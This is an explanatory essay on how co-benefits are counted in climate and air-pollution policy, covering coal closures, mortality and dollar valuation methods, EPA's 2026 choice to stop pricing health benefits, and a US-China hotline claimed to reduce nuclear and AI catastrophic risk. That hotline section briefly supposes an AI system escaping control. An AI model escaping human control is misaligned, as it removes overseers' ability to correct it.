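# Lessons from co-benefit accounting in climate and public health policy for interventions that reduce both nuclear and AI catastrophic risk

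## What co-benefits are and why they are hard to count

A co-benefit is a gain from a policy other than a reduction in the harm it targets. The usual example is a government closing a coal-fired power plant to cut carbon dioxide, which also stops the smoke and helps people downwind live longer. Economists and health researchers have spent decades working out how much of that longer life to credit to climate policy. The same problem now comes up in work on catastrophic risk, where advocates say some measures, such as an emergency line between two governments, make both nuclear war and an AI disaster less likely.

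Canada is a fairly straightforward case. In February 2018 its government proposed tighter rules on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power to reduce greenhouse gases. Coal units were also the country's highest-emitting stationary sources of air pollutants, as the government noted in Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Reduction of Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Coal-fired Generation* (2018). The Pembina Institute, a clean-energy advocacy group, puts the health benefits of the cleaner air at $1.3 billion through 2055.

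The best evidence that people do live longer comes from the United States, where hundreds of coal units shut as the power industry moved to natural gas. Jennifer Burney of the University of California San Diego compared satellite and ground measurements of pollution with county death records for 2005 to 2016 and estimated that the shutdowns saved 26,610 lives (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *We save lives and crops every time a coal plant closes*). The mortality rate fell by about 1% on average when a unit shut (WOUB, *Study finds coal closures saved thousands of lives*, 2020). *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults*, a separate statistical analysis of American plant retirements, found that mortality fell by 15 per 100,000, or 3.6%, mostly because fewer people over 75 died. The move to gas also lowered carbon dioxide emissions overall (UC San Diego, *Shutdown of Coal-Fired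 Plants in U.S. Saves Lives and Improves Crop Yields*). But many owners closed their plants for commercial reasons, so these numbers are evidence about closures rather than climate policy.

### The terms of the account

Benefit-cost analysis is a comparison of everything a policy gains and loses for society, measured against what would happen without it. For a coal closure, the gains include less climate damage and fewer early deaths, and the losses include the price of building other power stations. The sum looks like this:

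net benefit = (gain on the target + co-benefits) − (cost of carrying out the policy + co-costs)

The target is the harm that a government adopted the policy to reduce. In the Canadian case it was climate change, so the health gain from cleaner air is a co-benefit. A co-cost is a harm the policy causes outside its target, apart from the cost of carrying it out. In *Ancillary Benefits and Costs of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation*, Davis, Krupnick and McGlynn give the example of a climate policy that moves drivers from petrol to diesel, which lowers greenhouse emissions but can raise the risk to health. They also warn that ignoring the environmental risks of greater reliance on nuclear or hydroelectric power will make a climate policy's side effects look better than they are.

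Each term in the sum is an incremental effect, the difference between the outcome with the policy and the baseline outcome, only one of which will happen. The baseline is the projected course of events without the policy, including the effects of other policies already adopted. Canada had already regulated carbon dioxide from coal plants in 2012, and the Pembina Institute says that under those rules ordinary coal generation would have continued to at least 2053. The co-benefits of the 2018 proposal therefore include the health gain from closing plants sooner than the old rules required, but not the whole gain from ending coal.

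Baselines go out of date easily. In *Health and Environmental Justice Implications of Retiring Two Coal‐Fired Power Plants*, Martenies, Akherati and colleagues (2019) estimated what Colorado would gain from shutting units at two plants. Their emissions data came from 2011, but in 2016 one of the plants had installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. They therefore used two baselines, one with the recorded 2011 emissions and one with that plant's sulphur dioxide cut by 96.7%. Using only the older baseline would have counted the scrubbers' reduction in sulphur dioxide as a benefit of the closure.

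To include lives and construction costs in one calculation, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Martenies and colleagues used the US Environmental Protection Agency's value, also $10 million. They estimated that the Colorado closures would prevent about two premature deaths a year (with a 95% interval of one to three), worth roughly $20 million a year before counting avoided illness.

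Whether to count a co-benefit as a benefit or as a reduction in cost is partly a matter of preference. Davis and colleagues describe subtracting it from the cost of the climate policy, while other analysts add it to the benefits. A hypothetical policy costs $100 million and yields $60 million in avoided climate damage and $50 million in better health. Adding the health gain to the benefits gives $110 million in benefits and $100 million in costs. Subtracting it from the cost gives $60 million in benefits and $50 million in costs. The net benefit is $10 million either way, but the ratio of benefits to costs rises from 1.1 to 1.2. An analyst who does both counts the health gain twice and gets a net benefit of $60 million. This double counting is harder to spot when the two entries are in different documents or belong to different agencies.

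### Ancillary benefits and co-benefits

In the 1990s, writers on climate policy spoke loosely of side, secondary, collateral and ancillary benefits. On 27–29 March 2000, researchers met in Washington for a workshop connected with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does policy research for mostly wealthy member states, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In an overview written after the meeting, Davis and colleagues distinguish co-benefits, which policy makers deliberately took into account when they designed a climate policy, from ancillary benefits, which arise incidentally. They add that incidental effects need not be less important than the climate effect, and they concede that writers had not used the two terms consistently.

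The IPCC adopted the distinction in its Third Assessment Report of 2001. According to the report's section *Ancillary Benefits and Costs and Co-benefits and Costs*, most policies that reduce greenhouse gases also have other aims, often at least as important, and "co-benefits" are gains that were intended from the start. The report's *Glossary* defines "ancillary benefits" as the side effects of policies aimed "exclusively" at climate change. If most policies have more than one aim, few can have ancillary benefits in this strict sense, yet the IPCC used "ancillary" for most of the studies it reviewed.

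The deeper difficulty is that the label depends on whose goal comes first. If a health ministry closes the coal plant instead of a climate ministry, cleaner air becomes the target and the cut in carbon dioxide becomes the side effect, although the same people live longer. The IPCC accepted this in *Ancillary Benefits*, another section of the 2001 report, which says a climate or social gain can be direct, ancillary or a co-benefit "depending on the objectives of the policies". Two governments can also see one programme differently. According to the IPCC's *Critical Assumptions in Studies of Ancillary Benefits and Co-benefits*, what looks from abroad like a greenhouse gas programme may look at home like one in which local pollution matters just as much.

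Davis and colleagues saw a practical version of this problem in developing countries. A government that has serious smog but no commitment to cut greenhouse gases will probably act on air pollution to protect health. If analysts present the health gains as a by-product of climate policy, they may steer the government towards a poor way of cleaning the air, since there could be cheaper ways that do little for the climate. If the government was going to clean the air anyway, that plan belongs in the baseline, and analysts should credit the climate policy with correspondingly smaller health gains.

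The IPCC has since dropped the distinction. *Annex I* (2022), the glossary to a volume of its Sixth Assessment Report, defines a co-benefit as a positive effect that a measure aimed at one objective has on another, and treats "ancillary benefits" as a synonym. Its term for a co-cost is "adverse side-effect". Pathak (2025), in *The Assessment of Co-benefits in IPCCs Sixth Assessment Report*, still used the 2022 wording. This simplification seems sensible, because the total effect on society should be the same whichever ministry proposed the measure, and intentions are hard to audit. But part of the old problem remains, because a co-benefit is still defined relative to a target, and analysts tend to measure the target carefully and other effects only as far as time and data allow. Davis and colleagues suspected that health looked like the largest side effect of climate policy mainly because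 researchers had studied it most.

Co-benefits can be large enough to decide whether a policy passes. In 2001 the IPCC found that estimates of net ancillary benefits ranged from a small fraction of the cost of cutting greenhouse gases to more than the full cost. It attributed the range to differences in location and economic sector, and to disagreement about what to include and how to estimate it. Early analysts had often assumed a fixed ratio between greenhouse emissions and other effects, and Davis and colleagues argued against doing so. The coal figures support their argument. Burney's total is about 80 lives saved for each of the 334 units that closed, over at most twelve years. Martenies and colleagues' estimate for Colorado is two lives saved a year for five units combined. They counted only people inside Colorado, and the larger of their plants burned low-sulphur coal. They also predicted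 deaths from a model of air pollution, while Burney based her estimate on recorded deaths. It is unclear how much of the gap each of these differences explains.

### One crisis line, two catastrophes

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the first crisis line between nuclear powers, a teletype link, on 30 August 1963. The security scholar Steven E. Miller writes that its makers saw it above all as a way to reduce the risk of war, and that they thought a nuclear war would most likely begin by accident or misperception. In benefit-cost terms, reducing the risk of war was the line's one target.

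More recent proposals have two purposes. Ruhl (2024) argued in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that a line between Washington and Beijing could help prevent unintended military escalation and could also guard against accidents with the most advanced civilian AI systems. The two governments took up a similar idea in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, describes a channel meant for cases where an AI system has escaped control and for automated actions that the other side might mistake for an attack. The channel was still a plan on 10 November 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about it in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

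A two-risk intervention is an action claimed to reduce both nuclear and AI catastrophic risk. A foundation that works on nuclear weapons can count such an intervention as its own project and treat the reduction in AI risk as a co-benefit, while a foundation that works on AI can do the reverse. Each foundation's accounts may be correct, but anyone who adds them together may still count some of the same prevented disasters twice.

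Counting co-benefits requires a threshold for "catastrophe." In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger describes a forecasting project that defined a catastrophe from any source as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. By that standard, a nuclear catastrophe is a use of nuclear weapons that meets this threshold, and an AI catastrophe is a failure or misuse of AI systems that meets it.

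Anyone estimating the line's value then has to decide what counts, what to compare the line with, how to handle overlaps, and how to measure the effect.

A nuclear exchange that killed 50 million people would fall below the threshold of a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people. If a hotline prevented such a war, the benefit would not appear under either heading unless someone entered it as a co-benefit. The account should also include co-costs, since a false or misread warning could make a crisis worse.

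A new AI channel has to be compared with the channels that already exist. Ruhl lists two publicly known ones between Washington and Beijing, a line set up in 1998 and a military telephone link added in 2008. These are the baseline, as the scrubbers were in Colorado. Only what a new channel adds to them counts as its benefit, and one could argue that an agreement to discuss AI incidents on the old lines would achieve much of the same.

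Overlap is a bigger problem here than with coal, where warming and lung disease are separate harms. A nuclear war that starts through an AI failure is both a nuclear and an AI catastrophe, reached by a shared pathway. Officials would have to plan for something close to this. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that word of an AI incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Suppose that across 10,000 possible futures, a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents prevents three nuclear catastrophes and two AI catastrophes, and one event is in both groups. Adding the groups gives five prevented catastrophes, when there were four, because that event is counted twice.

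Crisis lines differ most from coal plant closures in how hard their effects are to measure. Nobody can observe the same county with and without its power plant, but 334 closures gave Burney many counties and years to compare, and deaths are common enough for a 1% change to show up in the records. For crisis lines, Ruhl observes that most of the messages are classified and that nobody can rerun history without the line. Founders Pledge, the donor-advice charity where he works, finds little empirical evidence on how well hotlines perform and notes that their most important use, to limit or end a war fought with weapons of mass destruction, remains untested. Washington and Moscow had no hotline during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but had one during the Six-Day War of 1967. Neither crisis led to nuclear war, so the kind of comparison Burney made gives no estimate of the hotline's effect.

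## How an emissions cut becomes a health benefit in dollars

Governments usually want a health estimate before a coal plant closes, when there are no death records to compare, so analysts predict the benefit in steps. They estimate how much pollution the policy will prevent, how much cleaner the air will become, how many people breathe that air, how many of them will avoid illness or early death, and how much people would pay for those health benefits. Analysts can do this without observing the whole sequence because researchers have measured the individual steps elsewhere and at other times.

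### From emissions to deaths

The first step is to forecast emissions with and without the policy. *Co-benefits of mitigating global greenhouse gas emissions for future air quality* (West, Smith and colleagues, 2013) compared two runs of GCAM, a computer model of the world's energy and land use. One run had no climate policy and the other had a worldwide carbon price. Both assumed the same pollution controls, so any difference in air pollutants came from the carbon price.

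These forecasts depend heavily on what people do when carbon becomes expensive. If they use less energy, air pollution falls much further than if they switch to a lower-carbon fuel. Davis and colleagues traced large differences between Norwegian studies to assumptions about this choice.

Analysts next turn emissions into concentrations. The most important pollutant is PM2.5, airborne particles 2.5 micrometres or smaller. Some PM2.5 comes straight from the chimney, and some forms later, when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the air, so analysts need a model of winds and chemistry to work out where it ends up. West and colleagues used a model that divides the world into cells more than 200 kilometres across at the equator. These cells are too coarse to separate a city from the countryside around it, and West and colleagues think the model probably understates how much PM2.5 city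 dwellers breathe. Markandya, Sampedro and colleagues (2018), in *Health co-benefits from air pollution and mitigation costs of the Paris Agreement*, used a faster model with built-in estimates of how each region's emissions affect the air elsewhere. The crudest method multiplies every ton of pollutant by a national average benefit per ton, regardless of whether the plant is upwind of a city or an ocean.

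The benefit of an emissions cut varies by location because it depends on how many people breathe the cleaner air. According to Davis and colleagues, higher population density alone made European estimates of the harm from power generation two to three times larger than American ones.

Analysts then need a concentration-response function, which gives the change in the death rate for a given change in pollution. The best source is a cohort study, in which researchers follow a large group of people for years and check whether those in more polluted places die sooner, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. West and colleagues took their PM2.5 function from a long-running American Cancer Society cohort and applied it to adults aged 30 and over worldwide. They warn that applying American results globally, and as far ahead as 2100, brings large uncertainties. Some older estimates relied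 on time-series studies, which compare daily deaths with daily pollution and so miss damage that builds up over years. Davis and colleagues say cohort studies can give three times as many deaths as time-series studies.

The usual formula for deaths avoided in a year is:

deaths avoided = P × m × (1 − e^(−β × ΔC))

P is the number of people exposed, m is their yearly death rate without the policy, and ΔC is the fall in concentration, in micrograms per cubic metre. β measures how strongly deaths respond to pollution. If a cohort study finds that the death rate is 6% higher for every extra 10 micrograms, β is ln(1.06) ÷ 10, or about 0.0058.

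Suppose, for illustration, that a climate policy closes a coal unit and prevents 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It also cuts sulphur dioxide enough to lower PM2.5 by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre across a region with 2 million adults. If 1% of the adults die each year, there are 20,000 deaths without the policy. The term in brackets comes to about 0.00058, so the policy prevents about 11.7 deaths a year. That is too small a fraction of the total to detect in a single year of the region's death records.

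For changes this small, the formula is almost a straight line, so halving the fall in pollution roughly halves the deaths avoided. Its shape matters more for larger changes. When West and colleagues tried a curve that flattens at high concentrations, their estimate of PM2.5 deaths avoided fell substantially. Such a curve lowers the benefit of a modest clean-up in a very polluted city, because an extra microgram does less harm there than in cleaner air.

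### Putting a price on the deaths

At $10 million per expected death prevented, preventing 11.7 deaths a year is worth about $117 million a year. Dividing by 2 million tonnes gives a co-benefit of $58 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Markandya and colleagues followed OECD guidance and set the cost of illness at 10% of the cost of deaths, because no method of estimating it directly was widely accepted. Including illness at that rate would raise the co-benefit in this example to $64 per tonne.

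Values such as $10 million come mostly from wage studies and surveys. For wage studies, economists compare pay in dangerous and safe jobs to see how much extra money people accept for a slightly higher risk of death. Surveys ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a reply by economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, cites a recent OECD review of this research that covers 277 studies and 49 countries.

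Wage studies measure the choices of working-age people, while air pollution mostly kills people who are old or ill. Davis and colleagues reported serious doubts about applying values from wage studies to air pollution deaths, and expected better research to lower those values in rich countries. One American study they reviewed had already cut its value by about 35% to account for age.

Poorer countries have fewer studies, so analysts usually take a value from rich countries and scale it by income:

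local value = rich-country value × (local income ÷ rich-country income)^b

The exponent b, called the income elasticity, sets how quickly the value falls as income falls. West and colleagues used 0.5, Markandya and colleagues used 0.8, and most of the developing-country studies that Davis and colleagues reviewed used 1. For a country with a quarter of the rich countries' income, these exponents reduce a value of $3 million to $1.5 million, $1 million and $750,000 respectively. With any of them, preventing a death in India counts for less than preventing one in Germany, which Markandya and colleagues acknowledge is a moral dilemma. Analysts who object can report the number of deaths without a price, but then they cannot subtract the policy's cost from its benefits.

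### How errors build up

The calculation is essentially a multiplication, so an error at any step carries through to the result. Suppose each of four inputs is typically off by a factor of 1.5, in either direction. If all four are too high by that much, the result is about five times too high. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the result will typically be off by a factor of about 2.25.

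Davis and colleagues report that routine choices of the mortality coefficient (β in the formula) and the value of a statistical life can change an estimate by 300%. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered any value of a statistical life from $1.6 million to $8 million plausible. In the coal example, the lower value and a time-series coefficient a third as large as the cohort coefficient give an estimate of about four deaths prevented and a co-benefit of $3 per tonne. The higher value and the cohort coefficient give $47 per tonne for the same power station, weather and population.

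Analysts often handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculate the benefit, repeat this thousands of times and report the spread. This works for statistical error, such as the margin around a cohort study's result, but a simulation built on the wrong model will give a neat range around the wrong answer. For doubts about the model itself, Davis and colleagues pass on a scale from the researchers Ari Rabl and Joseph Spadaro, with four grades:

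- "Well established" means that the models include the known processes, observations agree with them, and several lines of evidence support the estimate.
- "Well posed debate" means that large bodies of evidence support competing explanations, and different models give different answers.
- "Fair" means that the models include most known processes, but some parts may be untested and the observations are incomplete or somewhat inconsistent. Current estimates have a sound basis but could change considerably.
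- "Speculative" means that an idea is plausible but has received little study, or has uncertainties that are hard to reduce.

Different steps in one estimate can deserve different grades. It looks well established that PM2.5 shortens lives, since Resources for the Future points to decades of expert reviews that concluded this. The exact shape of the curve relating PM2.5 to deaths at low concentrations is closer to a well-posed debate. In 2000, the assumption that all kinds of PM2.5 are equally deadly would have rated fair at best, because Davis and colleagues noted that nobody had verified it, especially for particles formed from nitrogen oxides. It seems reasonable to grade a whole estimate by the weakest step that could change its conclusion.

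### What the estimates come to

The co-benefit estimates in the studies that Davis and colleagues collected in 2000 ranged from about $2 per tonne of carbon in the United States to $508 in Hungary. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the range is roughly $0.50 to $140 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the unit analysts now use. None of the studies reported co-costs.

Some of the spread reflects real differences between countries, but estimates for the same country also disagreed. Two studies of Chile found benefits of about $250 and $62 per tonne of carbon. Half of the larger figure came from children's higher IQs after a fall in lead pollution, which the other study did not consider. The study with the larger figure also valued a statistical life at $2.1 million, compared with $0.78 million in the other. Removing the lead benefit and applying the lower value to the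 rest reduces the $250 to about $46, so these two choices more than explain the gap. One study modelled the whole economy and the other added up individual energy-saving measures, but Davis and colleagues concluded that such modelling differences had little effect.

Two American studies of fairly similar carbon taxes differed even more, with estimates of $1.50 and $68 per tonne of carbon. The lower estimate covered only the electricity sector, treated particles from nitrogen oxides as about a third as deadly, and put a lower value on each death. The studies also differed in how they accounted for existing pollution law.

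West and colleagues' global estimates were much higher. They estimated that a global carbon price would prevent about 0.5 million premature deaths a year in 2030, 1.3 million in 2050 and 2.2 million in 2100, and valued the co-benefit at $50 to $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The range covers the three years, a low and a high value of a statistical life ($1.8 million and $7.4 million, before adjusting for region and growth), and the statistical error in the concentration-response functions. It leaves out errors in the emissions forecasts and the air model.

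By their account, earlier studies had found $1 to $128 for the United States and western Europe, and $6 to $196 for developing countries. They say their figures are higher because they used newer cohort results, counted ozone as well as PM2.5, and followed pollution across borders. They also looked further ahead, to a time when there will be more people, a larger share of them will die of heart and lung disease, and higher incomes will raise the value placed on avoiding each death. They think these changes in population and income are probably an important part of the difference. If so, some of the increase over earlier estimates reflects assumptions about the future rather than new evidence about pollution.

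The world average also hides regional differences. Two-thirds of the lives saved in 2030 would be in China, and the estimated co-benefit for India ranges from minus $20 to $400 per tonne. It can be negative because the carbon price leads people in South Asia to burn more biomass, and because the model predicts that changes in the monsoon would raise PM2.5 in parts of India. In 2030 and 2050, the average co-benefit exceeds the cost of cutting another tonne of carbon dioxide. By 2100, the cheap cuts have already been made, and the co-benefit matches only the low end of the cost range.

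Markandya and colleagues compared the health gains from cutting emissions between 2020 and 2050 with the cost of the cuts. They tested targets of 2°C and 1.5°C, each with three ways of dividing the cuts among countries. The health gains were worth 1.4 to 2.45 times the cost, before counting avoided climate damage. With the lowest value of a statistical life they tested, the gains covered only 70% to 91% of the cost in all but one case, so the finding that health gains alone cover the cost depends partly on that value.

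A government that chose the plan with the highest ratio of health benefits to costs would save fewer lives than one that chose the strictest plan. The highest ratio belonged to the 2°C target with each country keeping its current share of emissions, which cost $22 trillion and yielded about $54 trillion in better health. The strictest plan, which had a 1.5°C target and put the greatest burden on rich countries, had the lowest ratio, but its health gains were worth about $79 trillion.

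Most of the gains were again in China and India, where the health benefits alone covered the cost of the 2°C target. They covered 7% to 84% of the cost in the European Union and 10% to 41% in the United States. The global result therefore doesn't mean that every country has a self-interested reason to act.

The two global studies support each other less than they might seem to, because both took their emissions from GCAM and share an author, Steven J. Smith, who works on that model. Both also assumed a uniform carbon price across whole regions, while real governments use a mixture of taxes, subsidies and bans. Health co-benefits are probably large where many people breathe dirty air, but the dollar figure for any one policy could easily be several times too high or too low.

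### EPA stops pricing the deaths

EPA had estimated the dollar value of cleaner air for decades. On 12 January 2026 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026), it released a final rule on emissions from new combustion turbines, which mostly burn natural gas to make electricity. In the accompanying *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency said it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone.

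It argued mainly that its old estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected to single numbers where only a range was justified, and especially to the benefit-per-ton method, which treats a ton of pollution as equally harmful everywhere. It also argued that the effects become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner and more places meet the national air quality standards. On the separate issue of scope, it pointed out that PM2.5 and ozone had supplied most of the monetised benefits of many rules aimed at other pollutants.

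Some of this is fair, since Davis and colleagues wrote in 2000 that a single number is misleading, and a national average per ton does ignore geography. But their remedy was to publish ranges and grade the models, and they warned against letting "the perfect be the enemy of the good". They also suggested that officials uncomfortable with pricing lives could compare the number of deaths directly with the costs. EPA did not do that either. It counted tons of emissions and described the diseases in words, so its health estimate stops after the first step of the calculation.

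Resources for the Future replied that EPA had reported uncertainty for decades. The agency's software produces a range for each health effect as well as a central estimate, and its past analyses showed how much of the benefit came from air that already met the standards. The institute argued that a legal limit is a policy judgement about an adequate margin of safety, and that most expert reviews have found no threshold below which PM2.5 is harmless. It also complained of a double standard, because EPA gave only a few lines to the uncertainty in its cost estimates and still printed a net dollar figure.

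The rule tightens the limit on nitrogen oxides for some turbines and loosens it for some large, efficient ones that run less often. EPA estimates that the tighter limits will cost $19.4 million and the looser ones will save $53.2 million to $106.4 million, partly through lower fuel use, for a net saving of $33.8 million to $87 million. (These are present values at a 3% discount rate, which gives later years less weight.) The net saving leaves out the health gain from the tighter limits. It also leaves out two harms that EPA acknowledges in a different chapter: the looser limits will increase nitrogen oxides compared with the old rule, and equipment for meeting the tighter ones releases ammonia, which can form PM2.5.

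At $10 million per death, between three and nine additional deaths would cancel the saving. This is a break-even analysis, which calculates how large an uncertain effect must be to change whether a policy is worth its cost. It shows that whether the rule has a net benefit could depend on a number that EPA chose not to estimate. It doesn't show that the rule will cause those deaths, and the tighter limits may well prevent more deaths than the looser ones cause. For an earlier version of the rule, proposed in 2024, EPA estimated health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. That estimate doesn't apply to the final rule, which is different, but it is several times larger than the saving EPA now reports.

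EPA denies that it is ignoring health. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that declining to monetise an effect is not the same as declining to consider or value it. In principle, an official can weigh lives against dollars without writing down a dollar value for a life. But nobody outside the agency can then check how much weight the lives received, and anyone who reads only the net figure will treat the missing benefit as zero. Resources for the Future expects this to create a large bias towards rules that are too weak.

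The courts may not settle the matter. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush and now works at the law firm Bracewell, told NPR that the agency has to consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable requirement governs how (Bracewell, 2026). In its January analysis, EPA said the change would last until it is confident enough in its modelling, and set no date. It plans to investigate whether to separate the health effects of pollution at levels above the national standards from those at levels below them, and to seek peer review of any new method before it uses dollar values again. Resources for the Future thinks EPA will probably leave health benefits out of many more deregulatory decisions in the meantime.

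## Whether benefits outside a policy's target should count

EPA complained that many rules aimed at other pollutants got most of their monetised benefits from reducing PM2.5 and ozone. Better measurement wouldn't resolve this complaint, because an analyst who knew exactly how many lives a mercury rule would save by reducing PM2.5 would still have to decide whether to count those lives in favour of the rule.

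The standard view in economics is that a benefit-cost analysis should include every significant gain and loss a policy causes, whether or not anyone intended it. *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the 55-mile-per-hour speed limit that the US Congress imposed in 1974 to save fuel during a shortage. Slower driving also reduced road deaths. The lives saved were worth just as much even though Congress's aim was to save fuel, and an analyst advising on whether to repeal the limit would have made a serious mistake by considering only fuel.

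A policy's target can also change while its effects stay the same. Congress created fuel economy standards in 1975 to cut fuel consumption, then added cutting greenhouse emissions as a goal in 2007. The climate benefit of saving a gallon of petrol was therefore a co-benefit in 2006 and a target benefit in 2008, though the benefit itself was the same.

Counting only a policy's intended benefits can miss most of what it achieves. In 1990 Congress authorised a cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants, mainly to protect forests and lakes from acid rain. Most of the programme's monetised benefits have come from reducing fine particles (PM2.5), which sulphur dioxide forms in the air. Aldy and colleagues note that the strongest evidence on how deadly those particles are came after 1990.

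### The rule in American guidance

Ronald Reagan ordered federal agencies to regulate only where the benefits to society outweigh the costs. Bill Clinton changed the test to whether the benefits "justify" the costs, since some of both are hard to quantify. An agency publishes a regulatory impact analysis of the costs and benefits of each major rule, meaning one with an impact of at least $100 million in some year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major rules, gives agencies instructions for these analyses in its Circular A-4.

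In the 2003 version of the circular, OMB asks agencies to identify the undesirable side effects and ancillary benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives, and to add them "to the direct benefits and costs as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" leaves some discretion, but side effects go into the same total as direct effects. The 2014 edition of EPA's economic guidelines similarly called for counting all identifiable costs and benefits that are incremental to a policy, including ancillary ones.

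The 2003 circular is back in force. The Office of Management and Budget's *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4, “Regulatory Analysis”* (2023) announced its replacement in November 2023. President Trump ordered OMB to reinstate it in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), and OMB did so by memorandum on 12 February 2025. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, has no later one on the circular. Under the government's general guidance, agencies were therefore still supposed to add side effects to the total when EPA stopped pricing PM2.5. An agency can accept that rule and still give no figure by arguing that it can't estimate the effect well enough.

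A co-benefit can belong in a rule's economic analysis and have no bearing on whether EPA has the legal power to issue the rule. Much of the argument over co-benefits mixes up these two issues. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that presidential orders require benefit-cost analysis, while Congress largely wrote the Clean Air Act without asking EPA to weigh industry's costs against the dollar value of health.

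### Forty-eight air quality rules

To see how much depends on which benefits count, Aldy and colleagues reviewed the 58 major rules that EPA issued under the Clean Air Act from 1997 to 2019. They dropped ten for which EPA had not put a dollar value on the benefits, leaving 48. For each remaining rule, they used EPA's forecast for a single year with the rule fully in effect, taking the average where EPA gave a range. The results show what EPA expected before the rules took effect, and the researchers didn't test whether those expectations were right.

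They then had to separate target benefits from co-benefits, which EPA's documents don't always do clearly. They checked which part of the law EPA was relying on, which pollutants the rule limited, and whether a limit on one pollutant was really a means of reducing another. They considered EPA's own labels but didn't automatically follow them. Every benefit of reducing the target pollutant counted as a target benefit, so for an ozone rule they counted better harvests as well as better health. If the target pollutant also formed a second pollutant in the air, the benefits of reducing the second one counted as co-benefits.

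Some benefits could be classified as either target benefits or co-benefits. In 1998 EPA limited nitrogen oxides to reduce ozone drifting across state lines, and Aldy and colleagues decided that ozone was the target. They classified the health gain from fewer particles as a co-benefit of a 2001 rule on pulp mills, even though the rule explicitly limited particles as a stand-in for toxic metals. They treated fuel savings as a target benefit of three rules that EPA issued jointly with the highway safety agency, because that agency is responsible for fuel economy. Based on EPA's own legal authority, the savings could instead be a co-benefit, and reclassifying them would move about $130 billion from target benefits to co-benefits.

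On average, co-benefits made up about 46% of a rule's monetised benefits, but the share ranged from zero, when EPA tightened its PM2.5 standard in 2013, to 100% for several rules on toxic pollutants. Reductions in PM2.5 supplied 96% of the dollar value of all co-benefits and better visibility another 2%, so the debate over counting co-benefits in these rules is almost entirely about PM2.5.

Aldy and colleagues found that co-benefits were pivotal in nearly half of the rules, because without them the monetised costs would exceed the monetised benefits. However, five of the 48 rules had a net cost even with co-benefits counted, including the 1997 ozone standard, at $6 billion. Setting those five aside, co-benefits seem to have reversed the result for roughly 40% of the rules.

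The reversals varied with the pollutant a rule targeted. For all 16 rules that explicitly targeted PM2.5, the target benefits alone exceeded the costs. Among the rules on hazardous air pollutants, a legal category of toxic substances that includes mercury, 79% had target benefits below their costs.

Aldy and colleagues caution that co-benefits may look large in EPA's toxic pollutant rules just because they are easier to monetise. Their size therefore doesn't show that toxic pollutants do little harm, or that EPA regulated them for the sake of PM2.5. Researchers have worked on the health effects of PM2.5 for decades, while good methods for valuing mercury reductions are recent. Estimating another category of benefit takes time and money, and an agency has little reason to do it once it has shown that benefits exceed costs. A zero for target benefits often means that nobody estimated them.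 The 46% is the co-benefit share of only the benefits EPA monetised, and the share of all benefits could be much lower.

It is reasonable to stop counting benefits early if the only aim is to find out whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. If some benefits already exceed all the costs, counting more can't change the answer. But this works only if the costs are complete, including co-costs. Stopping early also gives poor guidance on how strict a rule should be or which of two rules is better, because the comparison will favour whichever one has effects that are easier to price.

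Critics are right that relying heavily on a single pollutant has another drawback. If the estimated death rate from PM2.5 is too high, dozens of analyses are wrong in the same direction, and their number gives no reassurance. According to *Rethinking Air Quality Regulation* (2025), from the libertarian Cato Institute, the assumed health benefits of lower particulate pollution helped to justify rules on vehicle emissions and even efficiency standards for refrigerators and washing machines. The paper cites OMB figures in which EPA rules account for at least 71% of the monetised benefits of major federal regulation from 2006 to 2016. The risk of a shared error is a good reason to examine the estimate closely, but not to set it to zero in rules that target something else while using it in full for rules that target PM2.5.

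### The mercury rule

The hardest test of the scope rule was the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limit mercury and other hazardous pollutants from coal- and oil-fired power plants. The equipment that captures these pollutants also reduces PM2.5. In 2011, EPA forecast that the standards would prevent up to 11,000 early deaths and bring benefits of up to $90 billion each year. More than 99% of the benefits came from reducing PM2.5, according to *EPA's Use of Co-Benefits*, a critical account from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association. EPA estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year, and the benefits it could quantify from reducing the hazardous pollutants themselves at only $4 million to $6 million.

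Under the Clean Air Act, EPA may regulate these emissions from power plants only if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". EPA had made that finding without considering cost, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Michigan v. EPA* that this was unreasonable. The Court didn't decide whether EPA could count the PM2.5 benefits once it did consider cost. Chief Justice John Roberts had raised the issue at the hearing, where he suggested that EPA was using its power over mercury to reach pollutants it would otherwise have to regulate through a much more difficult process, and he called this bootstrapping.

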